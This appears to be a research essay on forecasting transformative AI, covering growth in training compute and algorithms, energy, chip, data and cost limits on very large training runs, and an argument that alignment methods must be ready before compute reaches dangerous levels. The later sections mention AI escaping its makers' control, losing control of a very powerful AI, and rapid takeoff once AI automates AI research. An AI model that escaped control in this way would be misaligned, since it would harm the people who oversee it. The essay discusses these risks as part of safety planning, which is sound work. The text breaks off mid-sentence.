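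The comparison comes from a 2025 report card by John Crox on a later forecast by Davidson, whose growth rates were similar to Cotra's. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. That included a gain of 1.3× from algorithms, so it implies that training compute would grow about 2.8× a year. By Epoch AI's numbers, effective compute actually grew 10.7× a year. The report card's figure for growth in training compute, before any gain from algorithms, is 3.6× a year.

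Epoch AI's newer estimate for training compute, 5× a year, is higher than the report card's 3.6× because it is based on the largest language models since 2020, while the 3.6× is the product of separate estimates for spending, the price of compute and the length of training runs. Multiplying separate trends also gave a low answer in Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth since 2018. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a set of slides that uses Epoch AI's data, multiplies 3× for spending by 1.3× for cheaper compute and gets about 4×.

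| Annual growth | Expected | Report card | With 5× for training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× | 5× |
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 15× |
| Years for 12 orders of magnitude | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Date, counting from 2020 | 2042 | 2032 | 2030 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress reduces 22 years to 13, so Astral Codex Ten is right that this one mistake could account for most of the error. But if training compute grew 5× a year, correcting only the compute growth rate reduces 22 years to 15, and the hardware forecast would explain more of the error than the blog suggests.

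The first column also shows that Cotra can't have expected 3.6× growth a year for the whole period. At that rate, effective compute would have grown by twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, several years before her median date, so she must have expected growth to slow down later. The corrected dates have a similar weakness, because they assume that the fast growth of the early 2020s lasts until 2030 or beyond. One of the trends behind them has already changed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the price of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

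### Was the gain since 2020 really threefold a year?

The threefold rate comes largely from data that begin in 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain over that period to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Cotra wrote after that change, so only later improvements should lower her estimate of the compute required.

The figures above allow a rough check. If the better balance of parameters and text gave 3.7×, mixture-of-experts designs 2× and better data 3×, the combined gain would be about 22×, or a little less than 2× a year over five years. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain from reasoning raises the total to about 220×, close to the 243× that five years of threefold gains would produce. So 3× a year since 2020 is plausible, but only if you count reasoning.

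These factors are uncertain, and multiplying them may exaggerate the total, as it did in the experiments with small transformers. But the balance of parameters and text should matter more in today's larger runs, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that mixture-of-experts designs may be worth 3× and several smaller tricks together another 2×. Leaving out reasoning, Grok 4's training would be equivalent to only about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, a tenth of what a threefold annual gain implies.

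*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, argues that recent AI progress sped up because models began using more compute to reason while answering, which changed the relationship between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. By this account, Yudkowsky was right to expect a change in method that her model couldn't represent. A reader replied that the change matters less than it seems, because a model that thinks for long soon costs more than hiring a person to do the work. This limits how far developers can substitute thinking time for training.

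The same reply claims that estimating the training requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. But nobody can know how far off her median was until somebody builds transformative AI. If it arrives early, that could be because the requirement was lower than she thought or because effective compute grew faster. So far, only the growth rates have been measured.

Cotra's error was also larger than her forecast had allowed for. Astral Codex Ten notes that she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. One cause, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out, was that her model used fixed rates of progress for hardware prices and algorithms instead of a range for each, so it understated the chance of a much earlier date.

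Other forecasters did no better with some of the same inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, about half of them forecasters with strong records and half experts, to predict hardware prices, spending on training runs and the efficiency of image classifiers. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the strong forecasters' answers into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of the forecasts already looked inaccurate in 2023, although they came two years after Cotra's.

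### Later forecasts

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. Davidson's 2023 model also measured progress in effective compute, but it included AI speeding up its own development. As systems take over more tasks, they attract more investment and do more of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates, the model gave 2030.

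The model also forecasts how quickly AI would advance around that date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. An error in the growth rate of effective compute therefore affects both the arrival date and how much warning people have before it.

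The AI Futures model, which Kokotajlo and others published in December 2025, replaces the biological anchors with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. It extrapolates the trend in that length to estimate when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company's programmers. Compute still matters because growth in effective compute drives the trend, but nobody has to estimate how much computation a brain or evolution performed. The forecast now depends mainly on a guess about how long a task a system must be able to complete before it can replace those programmers.

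One of the model's makers initially put the horizon's current doubling time at 5.5 months, and the team's April 2026 update shortened it to 4 to 4.5 months. A month of full-time work is about ten times as long as a 16-hour task, or 3.4 doublings. That takes about 19 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months and 14 if each takes 4, so the revision brings this milestone forward by less than half a year. The difference grows if the required task is longer.

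The model uses effective compute differently from Epoch AI. It treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase, but at 10.7× a year, effective compute would have grown only about 300-fold in the roughly two and a half years between the releases. GPT-5's training probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's compute, so nearly all of the increase must come from other improvements, including reasoning. Combining a requirement from one forecast with a growth rate from another therefore requires checking how each defines effective compute.

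### What a tenfold gain buys

Once AI systems can do the work of the best human researchers, developers can use better algorithms to run more copies, run them faster or make them more capable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that a tenfold gain in effective compute could provide all three at once, with 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession.

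He also expresses the gain in ability as a 20-fold improvement in rank, like going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. He thinks rank may be the better guide near the top of the human range but understates progress beyond it. Computers now play Go so well that even the best player from a billion Earths might be unable to beat them.

The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations is thin, and Greenblatt calls the whole exercise speculative. Besides comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams, he looked at OpenAI's early reasoning models. Each did about one standard deviation better than the one before in programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Other comparisons suggest larger gains. The relationship between human brain size and IQ gives 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training record of AlphaGo Zero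 gives perhaps 2 to 4.

His main example is the first year after AI takes over AI research, when he expects algorithms to improve by about six orders of magnitude. A company might begin that year with 20,000 copies of its AI, each working 50 times as fast as a person, and end it with 20 million copies working 200 times as fast. The copies would also be about seven standard deviations more able. He estimates that effective compute normally grows about 15× a year, so six orders of magnitude would normally take about five years.

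Gains that grow with scale are a particular problem for this example. Greenblatt bases the six orders of magnitude on how fast algorithms improved in earlier years, when training runs were growing quickly, but a company can't build many new data centres in a single year. If the correction were about a quarter, as in Davidson's invented example, the six orders of magnitude would shrink to about 4.6, and the gain in ability to about 5.5 standard deviations. That would still take AI well beyond the best human researchers.

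## How far training compute can still grow

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given result requires, but the rest has to come from more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Nobody could perform a training run of 10^35 FLOP today. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which means that it can do as much arithmetic as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, Colossus 2 can do

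(1.5 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year

A computing cluster that could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days would need about five million years to perform 10^35 FLOP. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, would together need about 400,000 years.

Exponential growth would greatly shorten this time. If the largest training run grew 5× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 10^35 FLOP around 2037. At 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would reach that level around 2046.

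The earlier date is hard to reconcile with the supply of chips. To finish 10^35 FLOP in nine months, a developer would need about ten trillion H100 equivalents. If the world's stock grew 2.5× a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it would reach about 0.8 trillion by mid-2037, so the run would need about 14 times as many chips as would exist. At the same growth rate, ten trillion would be less than 1% of the stock by 2046. The later date therefore depends on whether chip production can keep growing at this pace for another twenty years.

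### Energy

A chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the least energy that chips of the present kind could use. A transistor must store enough energy to keep a one distinct from a zero despite random thermal motion, and present designs lose nearly all this energy each time the transistor switches. The smallest workable amount is between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules, and an operation on 4-bit numbers needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. Including the energy for the wires, the paper's central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule.

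The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. That lowers the efficiency limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The table shows the energy needed for 10^35 FLOP, how it compares with average US electricity generation in 2023 (477 gigawatts), and what it would cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

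| Hardware | Number format | FLOP per joule | Energy (joules) | Years of US electricity | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^22 | 4,700 | $2,000 trillion |
| Estimated limit | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 23 | $10 trillion |
| Estimated limit | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^19 | 6 | $2.4 trillion |
| Estimated limit | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 1.4 | $0.6 trillion |

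The estimated limit could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The table also counts only the energy used by the chips and assumes they run at peak speed. With cooling, networking and other equipment, an H100 uses up to 1,700 watts instead of 700, and a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed does less computation per watt. Together, these could mean that a real run needs up to six times as much energy as the table shows.

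Chip efficiency has grown by about 28% a year. If that continues, chips will reach the 16-bit limit in the early 2040s. In 2037 they would be around 40 times as efficient as an H100, which came out in 2022. A nine-month run of 10^35 FLOP on those chips would draw about 75 terawatts, more than 150 times the average output of all US power stations. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the power needed, but it would still be far too much.

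By 2046, a training run using 4-bit numbers on chips near the limit would need about twice today's US electricity output for nine months. A much larger world economy could conceivably supply that, but researchers would first have to make 4-bit training work well at a scale far larger than any they have tried. Other kinds of hardware could change this estimate. Ho and colleagues left out reversible computing, which recovers much of the energy that ordinary transistors waste, analogue chips, and chips that compute inside their memory.

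### Waiting for other chips

Even with unlimited energy, a developer can't speed up a training run indefinitely by adding chips, because some steps have to wait for others. Training processes text in batches and updates the model's parameters after each one, so each batch has to wait for the one before it. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers one after another, then back through them in reverse order.

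Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how fast this chain of steps could go. They assumed a network of 100 blocks, each with two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, partly because of overheads within the chip and partly because chips have to exchange results:

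100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per batch

Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens in each, the model would read 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, so the largest possible run is

6 × (4.4 × 10^14) × (8.8 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

A run twice as long can use twice as much text to train a model twice as large, so the limit grows with the square of the run's length. For a nine-month run, the limit is about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 500 times less than 10^35. To reach 10^35, developers would have to make the chain about 22 times as productive. They could do this by cutting the delays to a tenth and more than doubling the batch size without adding layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a cut to a tenth about the best that anything like present hardware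 could achieve.

Larger batches help because each adjustment draws on more text, which gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the model's parameters. Once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds little. Nobody knows how quickly the useful batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows tenfold when compute grows a millionfold. Using a faster growth rate reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek, they get a limit of 3 × 10^36 FLOP for a three-month run. Delays therefore don't rule out 10^35 FLOP, though developers would need either much better connections or a useful batch size that grows faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume.

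Delays and slow connections start to waste compute long before they make a run impossible. In a three-month run on H100s with ordinary connections, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data when the run reaches about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 times Grok 4's training compute. If the largest run's compute grows 5× a year, it would reach that size in late 2027. Developers can postpone the problem with faster connections, already on sale in 2024, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected to allow efficient runs of up to about 10^30 FLOP.

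### Training data and the length of a run

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^35 FLOP would train a model with 3 × 10^16 parameters on about 6 × 10^17 tokens. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed. The model would need more than a thousand times as much. Even with pictures, video, audio and repeated use of the same text, Epoch AI's highest estimate of the data available by 2030 was 20 quadrillion tokens, about a thirtieth of the requirement.

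Text could become scarce much sooner than that. The whole indexed web has enough text for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If the largest run kept growing 5× a year, it would reach that size around 2028. Developers could keep increasing compute by making models larger without adding text, but each additional FLOP would then be less useful. They could also use more compute for reinforcement learning, which generates its own data but works best on problems with checkable answers.

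Training runs can't usefully get much longer than nine months, because developers who wait can start with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the best length for a run is 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI estimates annual gains of 1.35× for the price of compute and 3× for algorithms, so g is 4.05:

1 / ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If the largest language-model training runs keep getting about 1.4× longer each year, as they have recently, they will reach this length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the gain from longer runs, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips or connecting more data centres.

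### Chips, buildings and money

Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia introduced the H100 in large numbers, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because its data ended before Nvidia recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

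In 2024 the main obstacles to producing more AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since the H100s planned for 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of one of the advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. But Epoch AI calculated that even if TSMC devoted all its advanced capacity to AI chips until 2030, the largest training run would reach only about 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

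Developers also need data centres and power for the chips. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and gas and solar plants take less than two. Connecting to the grid is slower. In 2024, a new American power plant waited an average of five years for a connection, and a transmission line typically took about ten years. These delays affect when a rich developer gets power more than how much it can eventually get, at least up to about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought expansion beyond that would take an unprecedented effort.

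Money is a tighter limit on very large runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024. A run of 10^35 FLOP would cost 100,000 times as much, or roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. The AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of the larger run would take 29 years to fall to a trillion dollars, and the price of electricity might keep it from ever falling that far. With 16-bit numbers, electricity alone would cost about $10 trillion even at the estimated limit of energy efficiency.

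### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The limits are much less severe for the runs that developers might attempt this decade. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. The increase in compute from GPT-4 to such a run would be proportionally as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

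| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | no fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

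Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It thought developers could get around the shortage of power at any one site by spreading a run across the country. Each parameter update would require a signal to travel twice around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, which would take about 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens, so distance wouldn't be the main problem.

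The forecast was about what would be possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. Two years later it still looks reasonable. The largest training run would have to use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, which would take until early 2029 if growth is 5× a year or late 2029 if it is 4×. A nine-month run of that size would need about 20 million H100 equivalents, less than 3% of the almost 800 million that will exist at the end of 2029 if the world's stock keeps growing 2.5× a year. Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, and OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will total more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

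No single site is yet close to the size needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, enough for about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. Developers would need a much larger site or several sites working on the same run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, still concluded that growth to 2030 was feasible, and listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the largest models of that year would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The largest run with a published compute estimate is still Grok 4's, so whether developers want a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is less certain than whether they could build the data centres for it.

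### Why leading developers can outgrow the world's supply

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip sales, and it can continue to do so only while the largest run takes a growing share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years, or roughly 4× a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Both companies could afford to rent chips that would otherwise have gone to others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models.

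Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

The largest training run probably still uses less than 1% of the world's compute, and that share can grow too. If training compute grows 5× a year and supply grows 2.5×, the share doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 10% in a little over three years and 20% in a little over four. A company that also has to serve customers and run experiments could hardly devote much more than that to one run, so this source of growth would also run out around 2030.

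From then on, training compute could keep growing at the same pace only if the world produced chips faster. AI companies and their suppliers were already spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. For training compute to grow 4× a year while the compute a dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world produces today. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically, in which case its effect would already be close to transformative.

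If spending stopped growing altogether, the stock of compute would still expand for years, because each year's money would buy better chips and most of the older ones would still work. After a period of 2.5× annual growth, the stock would grow about 1.9× in the first year of flat spending and 1.7× in the second, then gradually slow to 1.49×. The effect on a physical run of 10^35 FLOP would be much larger:

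| Growth in the largest run from July 2025 | Year it reaches 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5× a year throughout | 2037 |
| 5× until mid-2029, then 2.5× | 2043 |
| 2.5× a year throughout | 2046 |
| 5× until mid-2029, then 1.49× | 2061 |

### If growth slows after 2030

Some forecasters conclude that transformative AI is most likely to arrive while compute is growing quickly, and that if it hasn't arrived by about 2030, its chance of arriving in any one year will fall after that. In forecasts like Cotra's, developers cover another part of the range where the training requirement might lie with each increase in effective compute, so they cover less of that range each year when growth slows.

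Suppose you assign a probability of ten percentage points to the threshold lying within each order of magnitude of effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so the chance of crossing the threshold is about 12 points a year. If training compute grows only 1.49× a year while algorithms still improve 3×, the chance falls to 6.5 points. If algorithmic gains also fall to 1.5× a year, it is about 3.5 points.

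The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* makes a particularly pessimistic forecast that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, repeating the increase from the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. This is growth of about 1.5× to 1.7× a year, roughly what flat spending would provide. The essay also predicts that natural text will run out at around the same time, and suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. If so, and if the models of about 2030 fall short of transformative AI, it might take decades longer to arrive.

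The essay's claim about reasoning training is its most doubtful part, because the new mathematical results of OpenAI's models are hard to attribute to abilities already present in the pretraining data. But the essay could still be right about work where success is harder to judge.

Epoch AI also expects compute growth to slow, but sees no reason for progress to stop, because companies can train better models with the same amount of compute as algorithms improve. How much this helps depends on why algorithms have been improving. If part of the gain comes from larger runs, as the experiments with older and newer language networks suggest, that part will shrink when runs stop growing so fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and companies have been hiring at a rate they can't maintain for long. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. AI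 systems could do some of the work of additional researchers, but they would need chips too.

Chips may also improve in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. By one Epoch AI measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×, because newer chips have better memory and connections. These improvements could also matter for training, since reinforcement learning spends much of its time running the model to generate attempts.

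The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size, because Kokotajlo's question is about 10^35 FLOP used with the methods of 2020, so better algorithms count toward the total. Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year until mid-2029 and 1.49× a year afterwards. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since 2020 and continue to do so, developers would reach the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP in about 2031, less than a year later than without the slowdown. The more cautious estimate, which leaves out the gains from reasoning, puts Grok 4 at the equivalent of only about 10^28 FLOP. If algorithms improved 2× a year from that point, developers would reach 10^35 in about 2035, compared with 2032 without the slowdown. If algorithmic gains also fell to 1.5× a year after mid-2029, the date would be around the end of 2037.

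## The argument that alignment must outpace compute

Developers might reach the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP with the methods of 2020 at some point between about 2031 and 2041, depending on how fast training compute grows and algorithms improve. If that is enough to build AI that would be dangerous when misaligned, researchers need adequate alignment methods by the same date. The argument for this alignment deadline has four premises:

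1. Compute grows on a path that alignment researchers do not set.
2. At some level of compute, known ideas are enough to build AI that is dangerous if misaligned.
3. Compute does not by itself supply alignment.
4. Alignment methods must exist before compute reaches that level.

The last premise depends on somebody building such an AI soon after it becomes possible. If everyone with enough compute were willing to wait, alignment researchers could finish their work later without harm.

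### Early versions

Yudkowsky (2008) makes most of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, written for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He says that any technology that adds computing power lowers the sophistication needed to develop AI, but does not help make it "Friendly", his word for aligned. He therefore considers more computing power a net harm. He also jokingly restates the idea as a version of Moore's law, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

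The chapter also explains that the methods must come first because engineers can't invent friendliness at the last moment and attach it to a finished design. Somebody must have worked on it for years beforehand. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) described a possible failure in which researchers pile up algorithms that work, without understanding how the combined system works, and still believe that the result will be friendly.

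But the chapter gives no amount of compute and no date. Yudkowsky later pointed out that even if his joke law were exactly true, it couldn't be used to predict when the danger would arrive, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. The argument implies a deadline only when someone adds an estimate of the training requirement, as Cotra did in 2020.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view of hardware in *Superintelligence* (2014), with more reservations. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the passage, gives his main reasons. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, lets people build it with less understanding and more brute force, and makes it easier for small projects, which may be less careful, to compete. Bostrom concluded that more hardware seems bad on balance if you give future people the same weight as those alive now. If you care mainly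 about people alive now, faster progress looks better, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying.

The same summary includes a reply from Kenzi Amodei. We see no sign of alien civilisations, which suggests that something usually stops them before they spread through space. AI that escaped its makers' control could also spread through space, so it explains their absence poorly. Other dangers may therefore be worse than Bostrom thought, and waiting for safer AI would leave people exposed to them for longer. This is a reason to doubt that slower hardware progress is better overall, but it doesn't give alignment researchers more time.

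### Comparing dates, not speeds

Alignment has no unit like the FLOP, so it makes no literal sense to say, as people sometimes do, that alignment must progress faster than compute. You can count papers or researchers, but these counts measure how much work people are doing, not how much of the problem remains.

We can compare capabilities and alignment by when each reaches its goal. The alignment researcher Leo Gao describes a race in which capabilities finish when somebody can build AI that could cause an existential catastrophe, and alignment finishes when somebody can align that AI. The result depends on how much work each field has left as well as how fast it moves, so even a field that doubled its output every year could lose. Gao adds that finishing first isn't enough for safety, because capabilities will keep improving afterwards and alignment methods will have to improve with them.

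### A worked deadline

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that effective compute was 10^23.5 FLOP in 2020, about the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3. Suppose also that the training requirement has a median of 10^35 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, with a normal distribution over the powers of ten. There is then a 10% chance that the requirement is below about 10^31.2, because

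35 − 1.28 × 3 ≈ 31.2

If effective compute grows 10.7× (1.03 orders of magnitude) a year, as Epoch AI's figures implied, it reaches the median after 11.5 / 1.03 ≈ 11 years, in 2031, and the 10th percentile after 7.7 / 1.03 ≈ 7.5 years, in 2027. If it grows 3.6× a year, as Davidson's forecast assumed, it reaches the median in 2041 and the 10th percentile in 2034.

The table shows the chance that compute reaches the required level before alignment methods are ready.

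| Alignment methods ready at the start of | Too late, at 10.7× a year | Too late, at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14% | 1% |
| 2030 | 34% | 2% |
| 2035 | 91% | 15% |
| 2040 | over 99% | 45% |

A planner who aims for the median date accepts a 50% chance of being late. Finishing two years late could be much worse than finishing two years early, because it could mean losing control of a very powerful AI, while finishing early mostly means spending money sooner than necessary. A cautious planner therefore picks a small acceptable risk of being late, such as 10%, and aims for the date that carries that risk.

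Being unsure about the growth rate gives the planner less extra time than the shift in the median date suggests. If 10.7× and 3.6× growth are considered equally likely, instead of 10.7× being assumed, the median date moves from 2031 to 2034, but the 10% date moves only from 2027 to the second half of 2028. Almost all the early risk comes from the possibility of fast growth, and halving the probability of fast growth doesn't remove that risk.

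If effective compute has grown 10.7× a year since 2020, it passed 10^30.5 FLOP by November 2026. The illustrative distribution has about 7% of its probability below that level. Nobody has built transformative AI, which rules out most of that 7%. Removing all of it would move the date by which the probability reaches 10% to spring 2028 and leave the median almost unchanged.

The calculation also treats dangerous AI and transformative AI as the same thing. An AI might be able to do enormous damage, for example by breaking into computer systems, before it could transform the economy. If dangerous AI needs a tenth as much compute as transformative AI, every date comes about a year earlier in the fast case and nearly two years earlier in the slow case.

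However, if no useful method could be ready by 2028, research aimed at that date would be wasted, and researchers would do better to work on something that could succeed if compute grows more slowly. A field with many researchers can divide its effort between quick methods that might be good enough and slower work that would help if the deadline is later.

### Who decides how fast compute grows

Companies and governments could slow the growth in compute because they, unlike alignment researchers, decide how many chips companies buy. Yudkowsky expected this to be difficult because a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing a dangerous one takes agreement among many people, and stopping it may take agreement among almost everybody. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern considered whether anyone could slow hardware progress. He thought the case for doing so would have to be very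 solid, since delaying economic growth leads to deaths, and he said he couldn't make that case himself.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, is somewhat more hopeful. Leading AI projects need large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to restrain them. He also argues that rival countries may have less reason to race than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you may want to rush too. If you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that.

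This is different from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. But the difference helps only if both governments believe the risks are real. A government that puts the risk of extinction near zero has a strong reason to rush, which gives its rival a reason to rush too.

Alignment researchers can also affect *effective* compute, because their work can make models more capable. Methods that help people supervise a model on hard tasks, for instance, may also help developers train it to do those tasks better. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that such work can do more harm than good if it brings the deadline forward, even if it advances alignment more than capabilities, as some researchers say in its defense.

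### One threshold or many steps

The simplest version of the premise about dangerous AI has a single threshold, below which mistakes are harmless and above which one mistake could be fatal. Many people doubt that AI will develop like this. One sceptic, writing for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, points out that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, and that this mattered a great deal but changed society gradually, not explosively.

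That history is only weak evidence about a threshold nobody has reached. A better version of the objection is that developers will build many systems between today's models and one that could overpower humanity, and can learn from them. If an alignment method starts to fail, it will probably do so first in a system that can cause only limited damage, so researchers can study the failure and fix it. At each step, they only need a method that works for the next AI, which can then help them align its successor. A reader who replied to Soares called this "alignment escape velocity", meaning that alignment methods stay ahead of each new system even though nobody has solved the whole problem.

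If this is right, the single deadline becomes a series of smaller ones. Roughly as Carlsmith puts it, people at each stage need enough time to make sure that the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. The length of a stage depends on how fast effective compute grows. If each stage is a tenfold increase, it lasts about a year at 10.7× annual growth and nearly two years at 3.6×. In Ryan Greenblatt's example of AI taking over AI research, algorithms alone improve by six orders of magnitude in a year, so a stage would last only two months.

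According to *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier summary from the same reading group, Bostrom made a similar distinction, calling the step from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Governments could pass laws and learn from the results during a slow transition, but people would have only what they had prepared beforehand in a fast one.

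One reason to expect a fast transition is what *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls a computing overhang. If chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, then by the time somebody finds them there will be enough cheap hardware to run a huge number of copies of the resulting AI. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* was not convinced, arguing that an overhang can happen only once and that this one had probably been used up already.

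But training creates an overhang of its own, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Imagine that a developer trains a transformative model with 10^30 FLOP over nine months. The chips must perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If the model needs 10^16 FLOP/s to think at human speed, as Cotra estimated, the same chips could run about

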